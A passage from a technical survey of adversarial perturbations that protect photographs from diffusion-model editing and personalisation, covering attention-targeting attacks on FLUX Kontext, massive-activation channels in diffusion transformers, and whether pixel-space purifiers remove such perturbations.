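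The feature loss is also hard to interpret. The last entry, $f_{10}$, is the predicted noise, so the loss includes the model's output. The first entry, $f_0$, comes from the block that takes the photograph's code as input. An inpainting model receives this code without added noise, so changing the code directly changes $f_0$, and part of the feature loss works almost like an encoder attack. In an ablation that left out groups of blocks, both the downsampling and the upsampling features mattered. AtkPDM, by contrast, uses only the middle block. However, a raw squared distance gives more weight to blocks with more or larger activations, so the blocks' contributions aren't directly comparable.

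DADiff targets attention instead. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Make the Most of Everything*, combine three losses:

- The denoising loss, which the attack raises.
- A self-attention loss, which makes the outputs of the self-attention layers differ from those for the clean photograph.
- A cross-attention loss, which makes the cross-attention outputs resemble those for the clean photograph with a harmful prompt.

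The harmful prompt is a numerical encoding, not a readable sentence. Tang and colleagues start from the encoding of a normal prompt and change it over 500 rounds to raise the denoising loss, without limiting the change. They limit changes to the photograph to 0.05 but don't give the scale. The limit is about 13/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and about 6/255 if they run from −1 to 1.

They then retrained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DreamBooth on protected photographs of 32 people and averaged the results over five prompts.

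| Losses | No face found | Face similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising loss only | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Both attention losses only | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Denoising and self-attention | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Denoising and cross-attention | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| All three | 0.93 | 0.06 |

This is one of the few ablations that compare a plain denoising-loss attack with a feature attack within the same procedure. The attention attack alone was much weaker than the denoising-loss attack, but it helped when the two were combined. Shih and colleagues found the opposite on pixel-space models, where the feature loss worked and the denoising loss had little effect. The encoder probably explains the difference, because in a latent model the denoising loss can do damage by shifting the latent code the encoder produces.

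DADiff's use of many noising steps per round mattered at least as much as its attention losses. In every round, the attack divides the 1,000 noising steps into 25 groups, draws one step from each group, and adds up the gradients. With a single noising step per round, all three losses left 32% of pictures without a detectable face, compared with 93% for the full method. Anti-DreamBooth, which uses the denoising loss and one noising step per round, reached 37%. The attention losses therefore brought no visible benefit until the gradients were less noisy. However, the full method also computes 25 times as many gradients in the same number of rounds, and Tang and colleagues didn't give the single-step version extra rounds to compensate.

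*Dual Attention Guided Defense Against Malicious Edits* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also combines attention with the denoising loss. Its method, DANP, finds the image regions that respond to the words of an editing prompt, then lowers the cross-attention there and raises it elsewhere so that the edit changes the wrong part of the image.

### How a photograph enters a transformer editor

FLUX Kontext, a widely studied latent editor, changes a photograph according to a written instruction. It starts from pure noise and takes the photograph's latent encoding as input at every step.

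For a 512×512 photograph, the encoder produces a 64×64 grid of codes, which the editor groups into 2×2 patches. This gives 1,024 reference tokens, each covering 16×16 pixels. The image being generated has another 1,024 tokens, called target tokens, and the instruction has 512 text tokens. The editor joins all 2,560 tokens into one sequence. The editor's first 19 blocks, called double-stream blocks, use separate weights for text and image tokens, but the tokens exchange information through shared attention. The next 38, called single-stream blocks, use the same weights for every token.

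In each attention layer, a target token distributes its attention over the whole sequence. Writing $a$, $b$ and $r$ for the shares that go to text, target and reference tokens,

$$a+b+r=1 .$$

If a token gives 30% of its attention to the text, 40% to the target and 30% to the photograph, removing the photograph raises the text's share to 43% and the target's to 57%. The token still receives a full set of information, but all of it comes from the text and the target. Because the shares always add up to 1, an attacker can disturb an edit by either lowering or raising $r$, and the two changes have very different effects.

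### Cutting the photograph out

In *DeContext as Defense*, the plain attack on the editor's prediction error caused only mild blur and changes in lighting, and the person remained recognisable. The researchers then intervened on the editor's activations, removing the attention from target tokens to reference tokens while it ran. With this attention removed, the editor followed only the text and generated a different person. They show this result with example pictures and give no scores.

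The owner of a photograph can't alter attention on a stranger's computer, so the DeContext attack perturbs the photograph to get a similar effect. It minimises the average of $r$ over the target tokens, attention heads and chosen blocks. Each of the 800 rounds draws one of 60 editing instructions and one of the 20 or so noisiest steps, where the photograph most influences the result. The perturbation budget is 0.1, or about 13/255 or 25/255 depending on the pixel scale, which the paper again doesn't specify.

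On celebrity photographs with the prompt "a photo of this person", face similarity was 0.79 without protection, 0.68 after the plain loss attack and 0.12 after DeContext. On a second set of faces, the scores were 0.78, 0.60 and 0.16. Halving the budget raised DeContext's scores to 0.36 and 0.40, while increasing it by half hardly changed them.

The choice of blocks also made a large difference. Targeting the first 25 or so single-stream blocks gave a face similarity of 0.13, and targeting the last 25 gave 0.20. Targeting all the double-stream blocks was less effective, with a similarity of 0.52. The attack also reduced attention to the photograph in blocks that it didn't target, so the perturbation reproduced at least part of the intervention.

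DeContext is designed to make the editor produce a realistic picture of the wrong person. If it worked on the tennis photograph, the stranger would still get a picture of two men at a wedding, but not the two men from the photograph. It worked less well when the instruction called for a completely new scene, such as a mountain hike with a different pose. In such cases the editor's attention to the photograph was already low, so reducing it further had little effect, and the person stayed largely the same.

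The researchers reran the attack with the same settings on Step1X-Edit, another transformer editor, and face similarity fell from 0.62 to 0.13 for the same prompt. This shows that the method works on a second model, but it does not show that a perturbation made for one model works on another. They leave transfer to unknown models for future work.

### Making the editor copy

*Copying As Defense* argues for shifting attention in the opposite direction. It also began with activation interventions on FLUX Kontext, applied to more and more of the early double-stream blocks. The editor could still follow instructions with $r$ set to 0, but reproduced the photograph instead of editing it with $r$ set to 1. When a black square replaced the photograph, setting $r$ to 1 produced a black picture, while setting it to 0 still produced a picture that matched the instruction.

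These results are compatible with the DeContext intervention, because the two studies define success differently. Without access to the photograph, an editor can still follow the instruction, but it can't reproduce the person. DeContext examined whether the output still showed the same person, while the copying study examined mainly whether the edit went ahead.

The perturbation that follows from the second intervention, CaD, minimises

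$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-r_i\right)^2 ,$$

where $r_i$ is the share of attention that goes to the photograph and $i$ runs over target tokens, attention heads and the chosen blocks. Squaring discourages the attack from ignoring part of the picture. If every token gives half its attention to the photograph, the loss is 0.25. If half the tokens give all of it and the rest give none, the average share is the same, but the loss is 0.5.

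On FLUX Kontext, the attack runs only the first ten double-stream blocks, which cuts the time per step by nearly half compared with DeContext. It still takes about 11 minutes per photograph. It uses an empty prompt, so the owner doesn't have to guess what instruction a stranger will give.

The researchers compared four protections on FLUX Kontext and on FIBO Edit, a second transformer editor, with a budget of 12/255. They tried 15 edits on each of 20 portraits and 30 full-body pictures. A vision-language model judged whether each edit succeeded, and a lower percentage of successful edits means better protection.

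| Protection | Kontext, portraits | Kontext, full body | FIBO, portraits | FIBO, full body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 81.6% | 80.0% | 81.8% |
| PhotoGuard (encoder) | 78.0% | 81.8% | 82.3% | 81.3% |
| Plain loss attack | 52.0% | 44.2% | 52.7% | 47.6% |
| DeContext | 21.0% | 24.9% | 59.7% | 66.4% |
| CaD | 16.0% | 5.1% | 18.3% | 56.4% |

CaD did best in three of the four columns, but the plain loss attack beat it on full-body pictures in FIBO. The loss attack also looks more effective here than in the DeContext paper. On the Kontext portraits, the loss attack lowered face similarity only from 0.91 to 0.75 but stopped many edits. An attack can therefore disrupt edits even if it fails to hide the person's identity.

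Another comparison changes only the direction of the attention objective, keeping the same double-stream blocks, budget and number of steps. Minimising attention to the photograph left 80.7% of edits successful, and maximising it left 5.1%. The direction therefore matters a great deal in those blocks, but the comparison exaggerates the difference between the two strategies because DeContext had already found that minimising works poorly there. In the single-stream blocks, which DeContext prefers, minimising left 24.9% of edits successful.

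It is less clear that CaD works by making the editor copy. A good copy of a protected portrait should preserve the face, since the protected portrait still looks much like the original. Yet face similarity fell from 0.91 for ordinary edits to 0.33 with CaD on the Kontext portraits, and from 0.94 to 0.16 on the FIBO portraits. The researchers say the outputs are often lossy copies and note visible artifacts in FIBO's. The perturbation may therefore both raise attention to the photograph and corrupt the information the editor takes from it, whereas the intervention changes only the attention. They don't report how close the perturbation brought $r$ to 1, which would help to separate these effects.

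The protection may also visibly alter the photographs. In the Kontext tests, CaD changed full-body pictures by an LPIPS of 0.39, compared with 0.12 for PhotoGuard. The researchers computed a separate perturbation for each editor and didn't test transfer between them.

### A target in the predicted noise

*Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (Park, Kang and Ahn, 2026) also achieves strong protection without targeting internal features. It trains a small diffusion model to generate perturbations. The model first learns to imitate perturbations that PGD found, then improves its own by optimising the loss directly. Protecting a photograph takes about a second.

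The loss concerns the residual $r$, which is the predicted noise minus the noise that was really added. (This $r$ has nothing to do with the attention share above.) The method chooses a target image and computes its average residual $r_t$ once. It then maximises how far the protected photograph's residual $r_p$ extends in that direction:

$$\frac{\langle r_p,r_t\rangle}{\|r_t\|_2}.$$

All the protected photographs then produce errors in the same direction. A model retrained on them can learn one consistent bias, whereas unrelated errors would partly cancel. Park and colleagues tested this explanation by running PGD with different objectives at 12/255. Their face score multiplies face similarity by the share of pictures with a detectable face, so lower scores mean better protection.

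| Objective | Size of residual | Face score |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 40.5 | 0.406 |
| Make the residual larger in any direction | 57.4 | 0.346 |
| Match the target residual exactly | 33.2 | 0.360 |
| Extend the residual towards the target | 52.1 | 0.069 |

The ordinary denoising-loss attack, listed first in the table, produced the largest error but little protection, so direction matters at the output as it does in h-space. Exact matching does poorly because penalising the size of the residual also lowers the loss that the imitator is trying to minimise.

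In the main comparison, also at 12/255, unprotected photographs scored 0.443. AdvDM scored 0.345 and CAAT 0.346, so training the cross-attention weights during the attack gave no benefit over the plain loss. The encoder attacks lowered the score much further, to 0.151 for PhotoGuard and 0.152 for Mist, and the new method lowered it to 0.061. Future feature attacks on latent models should be able to beat these last three scores, not just AdvDM's. The comparison doesn't include HAAD or DADiff.

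The advantage carried over to Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the new method scored 0.076, and partly to SDXL, where it scored 0.461, compared with 0.662 without protection. The other methods tested on SDXL gave no protection. SDXL has a different autoencoder, text encoders and denoiser, so these results don't show which change made the other methods fail.

### Which ablations isolate the features?

To separate the effects of features from those of the encoder, an experiment has to control how far the latent code moves. None of the comparisons above reports that distance, though some still give useful evidence.

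HAAD's comparisons don't include a pure encoder attack. Results from Park and colleagues suggest that this omission matters, because PhotoGuard did far better than CAAT, while HAAD beat CAAT only modestly. The budgets differ, so this doesn't prove that PhotoGuard would also beat HAAD.

HAAD's transfer results also point towards the encoder. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, perturbations from versions 1.4 and 1.5 gave image-degradation scores of 30.4 and 30.6, slightly higher than the 29.6 from version 2.1's own perturbations and well above the 19.2 without protection. In *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models*, encoder attacks also transferred between versions, while the attack on the denoiser's ResNet blocks lost much of its effect. If HAAD depended on weaknesses in a particular bottleneck, it should have transferred less well. The two tests aren't equivalent, though, because HAAD's imitator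 retrains the model, whereas the earlier study used fixed editors.

The DADiff ablation changes only the losses, keeping the encoder and budget fixed. It shows that attention losses help PGD find more harmful perturbations, but those perturbations may have moved the code farther. The block ablation in *Anti-Inpainting* has the same limitation and is further complicated because its earliest features respond directly to the code.

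The best evidence for a separate feature effect comes from *Copying As Defense*, where PhotoGuard's encoder attack left about 80% of edits successful. The attack clearly changed the code, because face similarity on FIBO's full-body pictures fell from 0.84 to 0.46. The automatic judge was supposed to require that edits preserve identity, so it seems to have been lenient. At the same budget, attention attacks on Kontext stopped most edits. In these editors, a substantial change to the code isn't enough to stop an edit, but optimizing the attention loss produces changes that are. PhotoGuard did much better against retraining in the tests by Park and colleagues, probably because a retrained model learns to reproduce the altered codes, while an editor only uses them as a reference.

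This evidence would be stronger if the researchers had applied each loss directly to the latent code, with the same limit on how far the code could move. They could then test whether the perturbation makes the edit fail by redirecting attention. To do this, they would edit the protected photograph but replace the attention weights in the early blocks with those recorded for the clean one. If the edit succeeded, the perturbation must have worked by redirecting attention. If it still failed, the damage would lie in the content of the reference tokens, which the encoder had altered before the first attention layer.

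## Switching off a few channels in diffusion transformers

Setting a single channel to zero can remove fine detail from a transformer denoiser's pictures. In Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), a latent text-to-image model, each image token has 1,536 values, and the value in channel 810 is far larger than the rest in every token. When researchers zero this channel after one block, the picture keeps its subject and layout but loses texture, especially in hair and eyes. Like the attention interventions on FLUX Kontext, this requires control of the running model.

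### Where the large values come from

Massive activations are hidden values far larger than the others around them, and they recur in the same few channels. Gan, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations*, count a value as massive if it is more than roughly 100 times the median size in the same layer. Stable Diffusion 3.5 (SD3.5) has one such channel, number 676, which averages −44.5 across the image against a median size of 0.21. FLUX.1 has two, averaging 40.7 and −31.6 against a median of 0.13. The U-Net of Stable Diffusion 2.1 has none. In language models, massive activations mostly occur on a few special tokens, such as the first, but in diffusion transformers they occur on every image token.

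Each block $B_k$ adds its output to the running hidden state $z^k$:

$$z^{k+1}=z^{k}+\alpha_k\odot B_k(z^{k},t,c).$$

Here $t$ is the noising step, $c$ is the prompt, and $\alpha_k$ holds one scaling factor per channel, which the model computes from $t$ and $c$. A channel with a large factor receives more of every block's output, and the total can build up from block to block.

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Activations Are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers*, found that the scaling factors in SD3 peak at channel 810. The activation there stayed near 150 across 1,000 prompts but grew steadily as the noise decreased. They conclude that the scaling factors determine which channels have massive activations, because the factors and activations peak in the same place. Changing a factor and checking whether the massive activation moved would be a stronger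 test.

The correspondence study argues that these channels contain little local information because they vary little across the image relative to their average. This fits SD3.5, where the standard deviation is 0.5, about 1% of the average. It fits FLUX.1 less well, because the two large channels there have standard deviations of 4.0 and 8.5, compared with 3.2 for the tenth-largest channel. They vary more in absolute terms than an ordinary channel does, so they could hold a good deal of local information.

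### One or two channels in one block

A channel-removal experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model, record the hidden activations, and rank the channels by size.
2. Generate pictures with the largest channels set to zero after chosen blocks and at chosen denoising steps.
3. Repeat with the same number of other channels, keeping everything else the same.
4. Compare both sets with the normal pictures.

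In their 2025 study of local detail, Gan and colleagues removed the massive channels after one block and let the remaining blocks run normally. The altered picture scored higher than the original in 51% of comparisons by CLIP and 46% by BLIP, which measure how well a picture matches its prompt. It scored higher in only 2.8% of comparisons by HPSv2.1 and 7.8% by LAION-Aesthetics, which predict how much people will like a picture. Gan and colleagues conclude that massive activations are crucial for local detail and hardly affect meaning.

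Win rates don't measure the size of a drop, since pictures that scored only slightly lower every time would have a win rate of zero. HPSv2.1 and LAION-Aesthetics also respond to a picture's general appeal, so the evidence for the claim about local detail is mainly the example pictures. The random-channel control also consists of pictures, which show almost no visible effect from removing the same number of randomly chosen ordinary channels. The channel removed from SD3 is listed as 293 in the appendix but is 810 elsewhere in the paper. This is probably a mistake, but it matters because the experiment is about a single channel.

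The same researchers then used the damaged model to improve the intact one. If $D$ is the normal prediction and $D_m$ the prediction with the massive channels removed, their method, Detail Guidance, uses

$$\hat D=D+w\,(D-D_m),$$

which pushes each step away from the damaged result with strength $w$. For SD3, this raised the HPSv2.1 score from 21.84 to 28.65.

In *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (July 2026), Gan, Zhao and colleagues report the missing numbers for random channels. When they built the damaged prediction by suppressing random channels instead, the score reached only 23.42. This is the best evidence from either study that the choice of channels matters, although it measures the benefit of guidance, not the harm from removing channels. The method also improved quality scores when they extended it to FLUX.2, the image models PixArt-α and SANA, and the video model Wan.

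Largely the same team wrote the July study, and its win rates are the ones from 2025, so it isn't an independent replication. It adds a rule for finding the channels. The researchers average each channel's size over a small calibration set and select those above a fixed multiple of the median. They then suppress these channels gradually, keeping nearly all of their value at the noisiest steps and almost none at the end. In their ablation, the gradual schedule scored 28.65 and a fixed level of suppression scored 27.16. But the 2025 paper already reported 28.65 for plain zeroing, so it's unclear how much the schedule helps.

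Their own results also cast some doubt on whether meaning is unaffected. Detail Guidance raised the BLIP score from 66.7 to 76.5 for SD3 and from 57.6 to 80.6 for FLUX.1 when classifier-free guidance, the standard way of strengthening a prompt's influence, was off. If removing the channels didn't affect meaning, steering away from the output produced without them shouldn't improve the match with the prompt so much. However, a clearer picture may be easier to match, and the BLIP score fell slightly when classifier-free guidance was on.

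### Many channels in every block

In *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (May 2026), Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues found a much broader effect. They removed the $k$ largest channels after every block at every denoising step in FLUX.1-schnell, FLUX.1-dev, FLUX.2-klein, Qwen-Image and SANA 1.5. In models that process text and image tokens in separate streams, they treated each stream separately. They generated 5,000 pictures per model from ImageNet classes and repeated the test with more complex prompts.

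Removing the largest channels sharply lowered both picture quality and agreement with the prompt in all five models, while removing the same number of the smallest channels had little effect. Disrupting either stream reduced agreement with the prompt by a similar amount, but disrupting the image stream worsened FID and aesthetic scores more. Turri and colleagues plot each score as a percentage of its normal value for different values of $k$, but don't tabulate the drops.

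In a related experiment, Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers*) removed values from the conditioning vector. This vector combines the class label with the noising step and sets the scaling factors in every block. It has 1,152 values in their main test model.

| Values removed | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 7.17 |
| 448 smallest | 7.21 |
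| 2 largest | 7.85 |
| 8 largest | 523.76 |

Removing the two largest conditioning values hardly affected the pictures, but removing eight destroyed them. Size is therefore an imperfect guide to importance, and removing a few more values can turn a harmless change into a complete failure. Because these values are not image features, the results don't provide the missing figures for the five models.

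The comparison with the smallest channels is also a weak control. Turri and colleagues rank channels by the absolute value of their average, and zeroing values that are already close to zero necessarily changes little. Random channels are a fairer comparison, but their values are still much smaller than those of the massive channels. A better control would spread a change of the same total size as zeroing the massive channels over ordinary channels.

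### Why zeroing one channel affects all the others

Before each attention or feed-forward layer, the model normalises every token by dividing its values by their standard deviation. A single huge value can dominate that standard deviation. In SD3, for example, channel 810 has a value of 150. If the other 1,535 channels have a typical size of 1, the standard deviation is about 4. Switching off channel 810 reduces it to about 1, so the other channels enter the next layer about four times as large as before.

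In *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations*, Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) zeroed the large channel in Wan2.1, a video model, for tokens in the first frame and along the top and bottom edges of later frames. Zeroing the channel made the next block's updates to those tokens 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as normal. Raising it to 2.5 times its highest natural value cut the updates to about half. Zeroing also tended to lower video quality.

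A collapse after zeroing therefore doesn't show that the missing information was in the removed channels, because removing them may have upset the scale of everything else. Replacing the channels with their average over many inputs, instead of zeroing them, can help separate these explanations. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier researchers tried both on a language model's massive activations. Zeroing them badly damaged the model, while replacing them with their average made almost no difference, so the model depended on a large constant but didn't use it to store anything about the input. None of the studies of image models appears to report this replacement test.

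Even in language models, researchers disagree about whether these values are a side effect of the architecture or something the computation needs, according to *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026).

### Local detail or the whole picture?

Gan et al. and Turri et al. both report that removing massive channels spoils a picture's appearance, but they disagree about whether it also changes what the picture shows.

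The choice of stream can't explain this, because Gan and colleagues altered only image tokens, and Turri and colleagues found that disrupting the image stream alone weakened agreement with the prompt.

The effect of switching off a channel probably depends on how many blocks it is removed from. If it is removed in only one block, later blocks can add to it again and partly restore it. In SD3, Detail Guidance intervenes after block 6 of 24, so 18 later blocks could do this. Removing the channel from every block's output prevents any recovery.

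The number of channels removed probably matters too. Gan and colleagues removed one channel from SD3 and SD3.5 and two from FLUX.1, while Turri and colleagues varied the number, $k$. As $k$ grows, the removed set includes more channels that aren't massive by the 100-times-median criterion, and these may well store content. The results for the conditioning vector show that the damage can increase abruptly. Both lines of work use FLUX.1-dev, so removing the same two channels in one block and then in all blocks would separate the two explanations.

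Turri and colleagues offer further evidence that the large channels carry meaning. They used only the 12 largest channels to divide each picture's tokens into two groups, then compared the result with an automatic outline of the main subject. The overlap score (1 is perfect) reached about 0.5 in the best layer of FLUX.2-klein, compared with about 0.2 for the 12 smallest channels. Random channels fell in between. The large channels can be nearly constant across tokens and still produce this result, because the grouping depends only on differences between tokens.

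In their second experiment, they generated two pictures from the same noise with different prompts and copied channels from one run into the other, within the area of the main subject. The table compares copying the 1,024 largest channels, the 1,024 smallest and 1,024 random ones. The first score measures agreement with both prompts, and the second uses a vision model called DINOv2 to measure similarity to both original pictures. Higher is better for both.

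| Model | Largest | Smallest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 44.1; 20.1 | 42.3; 18.6 | 39.0; 14.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 42.5; 19.2 | 38.8; 17.4 | 40.9; 18.5 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 41.7; 19.1 | 41.2; 19.2 | 40.9; 19.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 44.5; 18.0 | 31.5; 4.5 | 32.8; 4.0 |
| SANA 1.5 | 41.0; 15.7 | 40.2; 15.7 | 40.2; 16.0 |

The largest channels transfer content clearly better than random ones in Qwen-Image, and by a smaller margin in the two FLUX.1 models. In FLUX.2-klein and SANA 1.5, random channels do almost as well. The 1,024 channels used are a third of the 3,072 in FLUX.1, far more than the two that Gan and colleagues call massive. The experiment shows that meaning can be moved between pictures through many of the model's channels, but it provides little evidence about the few largest.

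### Could a photograph switch them off?

The removal experiments show that these models depend on a small, structured part of their features. This dependence could be a weakness if an attacker could alter those features by changing a photograph, but their large values may also make a network more stable.

Fahradyan and colleagues tested this idea on a small image classifier and on language models. They zeroed the classifier's four largest activations and measured how often its predictions stayed the same under attack. The share fell from 39.8% to 21.9%, while zeroing four random activations left it at 38.8%. In a small GPT model, zeroing the largest activations reduced the share from 59.4% to 2.0%, while zeroing random ones left it at 57.3%. They argue that large activations keep the hidden state away from the points where neurons switch on or off, so a small change to the input is less likely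 to alter the computation. But zeroing the largest activations also lowered the classifier's ordinary accuracy from 71.9% to 59.4%, and a damaged network may be less stable for other reasons. Their theory leaves out attention and normalisation.

No one appears to have published an attack that moves these channels in a diffusion transformer by changing only the input image. The nearest evidence comes from image encoders. *Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025) used PGD with a budget of 8/255 to change the output features of three vision transformers. The attack also made the massive activations much smaller in DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, but slightly increased the largest ones in DeiT-III. So a faint pixel change can partly switch off such activations without access to the network's internals while it runs. However, the paper shows this for only one image per model, and the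 attack didn't target the massive activations.

A diffusion transformer may be harder to influence in this way. In SDEdit, the editor adds noise to the photograph, and the size of the massive activations depends mostly on the noising step. Changing an ordinary prompt hardly affects them, but an image optimised to change them might have a larger effect.

A channel's natural variation across an image gives a rough idea of how hard it would be to push that channel to zero. In SD3.5, zeroing the massive channel would take a shift of about 89 times its standard deviation across the image. In FLUX.1, zeroing the second-largest channel would take a shift of less than four standard deviations, so FLUX.1 is the more promising model for a first attack. Both are latent models, so the experiment would also have to record how far the perturbation moved the latent code.

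## Whether purification removes feature-directed perturbations

Purification is a demanding test for an attack on pixel-space models, because the purifier can itself be a pixel-space model. Purification and SDEdit are the same procedure at different noise levels. A perturbation that defeats pixel-space denoisers should either survive the purifier and spoil the later edit, or make the purifier damage the photograph. If neither happens, the perturbation hasn't defeated that purifier. The test is also realistic for an image's owner, since anyone who copies the image can choose a purifier afterwards and try another if the first one fails.

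### A pixel-space model as purifier

Xue and Chen built a purifier called PDM-Pure from the second and third stages of DeepFloyd IF. For a 512×512 image, it works as follows:

1. Shrink the protected image to 256×256 and, separately, to 64×64.
2. Add noise to the larger copy up to a tenth of the noise schedule, then remove it in ten steps with stage II. The 64×64 copy and a general text prompt guide the denoising.
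3. Enlarge the result to 1024×1024 with stage III and shrink it back to the original size.

This takes about 30 seconds on one graphics card. In the example pictures, adding noise up to a hundredth of the schedule left some of the perturbation, while adding noise up to a fifth blurred the details of a painting.

They protected images with eight attacks designed for latent models, purified them, and edited them with SDEdit. The table gives the FID of edits to images protected with AdvDM at 16/255. GrIDPure is an earlier purifier that denoises overlapping patches with a pixel-space model trained on ImageNet, and Adv-Clean is a simple filter.

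| Treatment of the image | FID of the edits |
|---|---|
| No protection | 166 |
| Protected, not purified | 297 |
| Latent-model purifier | 300 |
| JPEG compression | 296 |
| Adv-Clean | 243 |
| Crop and resize | 210 |
| GrIDPure | 200 |
| PDM-Pure | 161 |

After purification with PDM-Pure, edits of protected images were as close to real pictures as edits of unprotected images. Xue and Chen report that PDM-Pure was also the strongest purifier against the other seven protections. The latent-model purifier did not help, which they attribute to how well protections transfer between latent models. Its encoder is vulnerable to the perturbations, so its denoiser starts from an already damaged encoding.

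Part of PDM-Pure's result may come from shrinking the image rather than from the denoiser. If shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, independent speckle of 16/255 falls to about 8/255 in the 256×256 copy and 2/255 in the 64×64 copy, before any denoising. Cropping and resizing alone brought the FID down to 210. GrIDPure doesn't shrink the image and still reached 200, so pixel-space denoising clearly helps. Running PDM-Pure's resizing steps without the denoiser would have shown how much the denoiser adds.

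None of the eight attacks targeted DeepFloyd IF or any other pixel-space model. The experiment shows that a pixel-space model can remove perturbations made to attack latent models, but not whether it can remove perturbations made to disturb a pixel-space denoiser's features.

### AtkPDM's defence tests

Shih and colleagues tested their feature-directed attack against three defences, using the AtkPDM+ images of churches. The first purified each image with Stable Diffusion 1.5 from step 100. The second cropped 20% of the image and enlarged the rest, and the third compressed it as a JPEG at quality 25. The table compares the resulting edits with the clean edits.

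| Defence | SSIM | LPIPS | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| Latent-model purifier | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Crop and resize | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| JPEG compression | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.79 |

No defence weakened the attack, and Shih and colleagues note with surprise that all three seemed to strengthen it. A simpler explanation is that the defences themselves change the picture. Cropping enlarges the building and moves its edges, so even an unattacked photograph would produce a different edit after cropping. If the researchers compared the defended images with edits of the untouched originals, part of the rise from 0.33 to 0.42 is unrelated to the perturbation. Applying each defence to clean photographs would have given the right baseline, but the table doesn't include that test. The results rule out a full recovery of the clean edit, but the defence's own damage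 could hide a partial recovery.

The choice of purifier also made the test easier for the attack to pass. Xue and Chen had already found that a latent-model purifier doesn't remove perturbations made for latent models. AtkPDM+ has a further advantage because it searches through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model that Shih and colleagues used as the purifier. Every AtkPDM+ image is decoded from a latent code, and encoding it again should return roughly the same code. The autoencoder therefore removes little of the perturbation, leaving only a light round of latent denoising to remove the rest.

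The most important gap in the tests is that none of the three defences is a pixel-space purifier. The attack's perturbations do spoil SDEdit edits from step 500, where there is far more noise than in ordinary purification. But the editor in that test was the small church model that the attack was optimised against, and someone who wants to edit a protected photograph of a church could first clean it with a different, much stronger model.

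The outcome is hard to predict. AtkPDM+ produces the kind of smooth, image-like change that denoising tends to preserve, and the perturbations of Shaar and colleagues, which also came from Stable Diffusion's decoder, often fooled classifiers after DiffPure. But when Shih and colleagues attacked DeepFloyd IF directly, its edits changed little. That is the closest result for a strong pixel-space model, and PDM-Pure uses the same system, so it might also handle AtkPDM+ images well. If PDM-Pure restored the clean edits, the bottleneck weakness would be a property of a few small models, and a simple purifier would defeat the protection. If the edits stayed spoiled, the perturbation would have to be a change that even a strong model preserves as part of the picture.

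### Why purifiers are hard to attack

AntiPure, the method of Yang and colleagues, attacks a pixel-space purifier on purpose. They consider two opposite ways of defeating one. The perturbation could pass through the purifier unchanged and then disrupt the next model, or it could make the purifier change the photograph as much as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le b}\ \left\|\mathrm{Pure}(x_0+\delta)-(x_0+\delta)\right\|_\infty .$$

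They chose the second. When they purified a clean photograph and its attacked version 100 times each at two noise levels, the outputs varied far more from run to run than the two inputs differed from each other. To survive purification intact, a perturbation would need fine control over the output, which the purifier's randomness prevents. Liu and Wei found the same pattern in classifier defences.

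Yang and colleagues give three reasons why purifiers are harder to disturb than the latent models that imitators retrain. The purifier has no encoder to exploit. Its weights are frozen, so a perturbed photograph can't corrupt them, whereas an imitator who fine-tunes a model on protected photographs builds the errors into the model. Finally, the purifier starts at a low noise level, after the steps that would normally determine an image's layout.

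Their evidence for the second reason is weak. They attacked MasaCtrl, an editing method that needs no training, and found little damage. But they perturbed the latent code directly, which also left the encoder out of the test. PhotoGuard's pixel attacks spoil edits by latent models with frozen weights, so frozen weights alone can't be the obstacle.

The third reason is much stronger, and a short calculation shows why. An error of size $e$ in the predicted noise shifts the estimate of the clean image by

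$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\;e .$$

AntiPure's main tests use a purifier that starts from step 10, where the factor is about 0.044 on the standard schedule. Even if the denoiser were off by one standard deviation on every noise value, the estimate would move by only about 5.6 levels out of 255. At step 500, where Shih and colleagues start their edits, the factor is about 3.4, and the same error would move the estimate by more than the range of pixel values. Repeating the purification from step 10 can add small errors together, but each pass has little ability to make large changes.

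### How AntiPure works

Because it can't easily change the layout, AntiPure aims at fine texture. It adds two terms to the denoising loss.

Patch-wise frequency guidance uses the denoiser's estimate of the clean image, $\hat x_0$. It cuts the estimate into patches of $s\times s$ pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform, which writes each patch as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns. The term is the average of the quarter of the coefficients that are high-frequency in both directions:

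$$L_{\text{freq}}=\sigma\!\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{patches}}\,\frac{4}{s^2}\sum_{m,n=s/2}^{s-1}\mathrm{DCT}(\hat x_0)_{m,n}\right).$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. With 8×8 patches, for example, the sum covers 16 of the 64 coefficients. The formula averages the signed coefficients, so the attack gains most by pushing all of them upwards in every patch. This adds a similar fine pattern everywhere, and Yang and colleagues describe the result as a uniform grid. They chose high frequencies because the purifier controls them less tightly than large structures, and because viewers notice such changes less.

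Erroneous timestep guidance runs the denoiser twice on the same noised image, once with the correct timestep $t$ and once with an incorrect timestep, 999, and optimizes the perturbation to make the two noise predictions similar. Normal inputs at step 999 are almost all noise, so a denoiser given that timestep would treat most of the image as noise. The perturbation is meant to cause some of the same behaviour at low-noise steps.

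The complete objective, which PGD maximises, is

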